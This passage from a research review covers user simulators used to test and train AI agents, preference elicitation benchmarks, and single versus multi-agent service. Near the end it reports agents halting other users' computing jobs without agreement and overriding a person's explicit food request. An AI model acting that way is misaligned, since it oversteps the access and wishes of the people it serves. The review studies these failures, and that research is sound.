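where M is the simulator's figure and H is people's. GPT-4o scores about 7 for short messages and 48 for politeness. The researchers average such scores within four groups of features. They then average the four results with two further measures: how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and how closely the agent's success rates match at five levels of difficulty. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the researchers could also score people against other people:

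| Part of the index | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People |
|---|---|---|
| writing style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| amount and timing of information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| clarification and certainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| reactions to problems | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| agent's success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| overall | 76.0 | 92.7 |

About two fifths of the overall gap comes from writing style, which includes details such as the use of dashes. Some of these details probably don't affect the agent, so a low index doesn't necessarily mean a simulator gives misleading test results.

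Success rates are more direct evidence. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with some. Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher rates to simulators giving complete information early, staying cooperative when the agent makes mistakes and rarely getting angry. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, but apparently because those models followed the task instructions poorly.

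Instructions alone don't reliably make a simulator more realistic. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. Its politeness moved closer to people's, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users also make mistakes that affect an agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that in nearly a quarter of successful runs on τ-bench tasks, the simulated user had broken its instructions. An agent may get credit for a success that the simulated user's mistake made easier.

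The problem has continued with newer models. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82 to 84 percent of τ-bench conversations when one of three leading models played the customer. It compares this with 63.6 percent when people played the customer. But that is the same figure Zhou and colleagues obtained with the older GPT-5.2 agent, so part of the difference may come from the better agent.

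### Who decides whether the agent did well

Zhou and colleagues also had both people and language models rate each conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much higher than people did. Its ratings exceeded theirs by 55 percent of the length of the scale for how human the agent seemed, and by 18 percent for the agent's overall performance. It gave slightly lower ratings than people did for whether the agent had completed the task.

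The automatic rule's scores often differed from people's judgments as well. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and about a third of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same whichever score the rule gave.

People may have been wrong in some of these cases. Someone playing a customer can overlook a wrong database entry, and later checks found faults in some τ-bench tasks and rules. A customer can also be satisfied with a clear explanation of why a refund isn't possible, but a single number can't show whether the customer received that explanation or a refund. An agent trained only on this rule would learn little about what people liked or disliked in the conversation.

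The participants were also following a script. They lived in the United States, mostly spoke English as their first language, and had none of their own money at stake. Customers with a real complaint might be even less patient, or might try harder to help the agent understand.

### Two simulators with the same kind of goal

To test how much the simulator matters for training, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the judges. The simplest simulator was a language model told to play a user with a given goal. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real users had sent to chatbots, and it also received a goal for each conversation.

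The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each turn, participants saw answers from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. Over at least five turns, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95 percent interval 46.5 to 54.9), so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1 percent of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 percent with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

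The role-playing simulator would not have revealed this difference. These are the judges' scores out of 100 when each assistant talked to three simulators, the last of which Suh and colleagues had fitted to a separate set of later conversations:

| Assistant | Role-playing simulator | Fitted simulator | Fitted to later conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
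| trained with the fitted simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with role-play learned to please a cooperative partner, and much of what it learned didn't carry over to less cooperative ones.

More elaborate role-play helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of requests from real users, the assistant trained with the simplest of the three role-playing simulators beat the untrained assistant 55 percent of the time. This rose to 60 percent when the simulator began with a real user's first message, and to 61 percent when it also had a personality such as "impatient". The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 68 percent of the time. Using a larger language model for the role-play brought no clear gain, but a larger fitted simulator raised the win rate to 75 percent. The benefit was greatest in creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or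 coding.

The experiment shows that giving a simulated user the right goal isn't enough if it pursues that goal unrealistically. Laidlaw and colleagues found something similar with their eight models of a builder, which all had the blueprint but produced helpers of very different quality. The experiment doesn't show that goals are unimportant, because no condition left the goal out. Both simulators received a goal, and the judges used it to score the assistant.

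Azaria suggested that the lower level of a two-level model could be trained in simulation. Given this result, that level seems to need human data too, at least in conversation.

Phan and colleagues trained their user simulator, MIMESIS, partly on conversations in which users had reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the answer. Azaria had proposed collecting such explanations to learn people's utility functions. MIMESIS learned from them to write a private thought before each message. Phan and colleagues also trained it to show 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify.

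Agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher with each of nine other simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. But no people tested these agents, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the other training. Suh and colleagues found a smaller improvement, but it is better evidence of a benefit to people.

### Measuring a simulator's faults

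Developers who can't afford a study with people need another way to choose a user simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing measures could detect a bad one. They introduced ten faults into simulated users who worked with agents on things such as web apps and games. One fault replaced the user's goal with another, a second removed the user's requirements, and a third made the user approve broken work.

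Each of three existing sets of measures detected five or six of the ten faults. All three missed a user who favoured one agent, although the favouritism changed how the agents ranked. Their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work than for normal users.

The researchers then designed their own measures, which detected all ten faults, but this test was easier than it sounds because they had already seen which faults the other measures missed. When they applied the new measures to six simulators and 351 real sessions, the simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like people. A developer who only wants to know which of two agents is better might reasonably choose a different simulator than a developer who wants to find out how an agent will annoy its users.

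### Goals that users leave unstated

In all these tests, the simulated user can reveal its goal during the conversation, but real users often leave out details because they assume the agent already knows them. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay their rent. The person expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from their current account and leaves them overdrawn.

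Sikes and Sreedharan tested language models on planning puzzles in which a person has several goals, but the agent's instructions include only some of them. The person is also mistaken about the starting situation. The model receives the instructions, the actual starting situation, the person's mistaken version of it, and the plan the person expected the agent to follow. It then has to list all the person's goals. For example, if the expected plan includes preparing a camera that the stated goals don't require, the person may also want a photograph.

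None of the four models asked a question, but they had been instructed to name the goals immediately. In a second experiment, models were instructed to ask questions first, and a fifth model played the person and answered them. The table shows the results for two models on three kinds of puzzle. An answer is fully correct if it includes every missing goal and no invented ones.

| Model and puzzle | Missing goals found, before → after asking | Fully correct, before → after asking |
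|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stacking blocks | 33% → 66% | 18% → 55% |
| Gemma, planetary rovers | 48% → 60% | 29% → 39% |
| Gemma, satellites | 30% → 37% | 8% → 9% |
| Qwen, stacking blocks | 44% → 47% | 27% → 35% |
| Qwen, planetary rovers | 75% → 70% | 56% → 52% |
| Qwen, satellites | 55% → 51% | 15% → 16% |

Asking helped Gemma a great deal with blocks but made Qwen slightly worse with rovers. One reason is that both models invented more goals after asking. The share of answers with invented goals rose from 17 to 33 percent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 percent for Qwen. The simulated person was also unreliable. It sometimes listed every goal, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information. The models were fairly small, and the puzzles are very different from a conversation about rent, so the experiment doesn't show how well a leading assistant would do.

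*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested stronger agents on more familiar tasks. Seven agents operated a simulated iPhone for a fictional user with 3,051 recorded past activities. The 130 tasks were deliberately vague, such as booking "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent could work out the restaurant from past reservations but had to ask about the time and party size.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6 percent of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7 percent of tasks. It could operate the apps but often made the wrong choice for the user. In one kind of error, an agent booked a return flight on the dates the app had already filled in, without treating them as something the user might care about.

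Ning and colleagues measure the agents' questions in two ways:

recall = needed details the agent asked for ÷ all details that only the user could supply

precision = needed details the agent asked for ÷ all details the agent asked for

The agent with the highest recall asked about only 44 percent of what it couldn't know. Precision ranged from 60 to 77 percent. Giving the agents more of the user's history improved their guesses about habits and reduced unnecessary questions, but didn't make them better at noticing what they couldn't learn from it.

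Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to look for gaps and ask before starting raised its recall from 26 to 85 percent and its success rate from 39 to 54 percent, but lowered its precision from 60 to 43 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a needless question annoys the user compared with a wrong booking. iPrefBench counts both kinds of error but doesn't measure how much each one bothers the user.

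Training may give an agent better judgement about when to ask questions than a general instruction to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6 percent of vague instructions. It correctly judged whether a question was necessary for 84 percent of all instructions, vague and clear.

Other benchmarks cover user preferences that matter only later or that change. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an agent can ask about a preference that it doesn't need for the current task but will need for a later one. Eight leading agents scored at least 62 points lower than an agent that had been told the preference, and prompting them to ask helped little. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests agents with users whose preferences change during the task, because earlier benchmarks had kept them fixed.

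### One agent for everyone, or one each

An agent may also have to deal with several people who want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. Some teams could send messages to one another and others could not. The researchers used five models and 77 scenarios in four environments:

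- In 25 scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs.
- In 3 scenarios, four programmers wanted to add their changes to a shared project before a deadline, but there wasn't time to test them all.
- In 24 scenarios, urgent patients contacted a clinic with a full calendar. Fitting one in meant moving a routine appointment and finding that patient another time.
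- In 25 scenarios, a group ordered food or arranged a restaurant table or a trip together. One person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The results below are for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The third gives the share of urgent patients who were seen on time while the other patient also got a booking.

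| Environment | One agent for everyone | One each, with messages | One each, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| computing budget | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| shared project | 92% | 81% | – |
| clinic | 84% | 70% | 81% |

In the group bookings, a single agent met the specific request about twice as often as teams that exchanged messages, and teams without messages rarely met it. The gaps also varied by model. When patients' information arrived over several calls to the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 92.6 percent of cases as a single agent and 56.9 percent as a team.

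Messaging mattered most where agents had no other way to learn what the others needed. At the clinic, agents could read shared patient notes and the calendar even without messaging. For four of the five models, clinic teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it.

### Failures of coordination and failures to represent goals

Each agent received its own user's request at the start, so the teams' poor results don't show that the agents were unaware of what their users wanted. In several cases, the agents had enough information between them but didn't combine it.

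In the shared project, which is the clearest example, the single agent almost always added more valuable changes first, while in teams only 19 to 49 percent of pairs of changes went in the right order. When the researchers told a team of Opus 5 agents the order of priority, it did about as well as the best teams with a leader, which reached 97 percent of the possible value. Those agents needed to know only how the goals ranked against one another, not anything more about their own user's goals.

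With the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted also fell as teams grew, from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents did act, but about four to seven times per run they stopped or cut back other people's jobs without agreement. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, though presumably not for the people whose jobs were stopped.

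Much of the problem in the group bookings was timing. Teams nearly always sent the specific request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering only 47 to 67 percent of the time. The researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams met the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent without the check.

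But timing can't explain all the failures. Even when the ordering agent could see the request, the agent met it only 56 to 68 percent of the time. At least one agent overrode the request in roughly two thirds to three quarters of runs, for instance by removing the requested dish. In such cases an agent had access to another person's goal but didn't give it enough weight, although the researchers couldn't establish that the overrides caused the final failures.

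The clinic had both kinds of failure. When information arrived in pieces, one agent had all the facts for only 47 percent of the urgent patients Sonnet 5's teams missed. For the rest, no agent could have fully understood how urgent the case was. Opus 5's agents more often had the facts and still booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The Opus 5 teams' score rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent with clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. That was higher than the score of the single agent, which didn't have these instructions.

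A team leader also helped with the computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the single agent. The leader could compare different people's jobs because the researchers had assigned each job a value, which the scripted users' messages conveyed through deadlines and consequences. Real users who learned that the leader gave priority to urgent work would have a reason to exaggerate how urgent their own jobs were.
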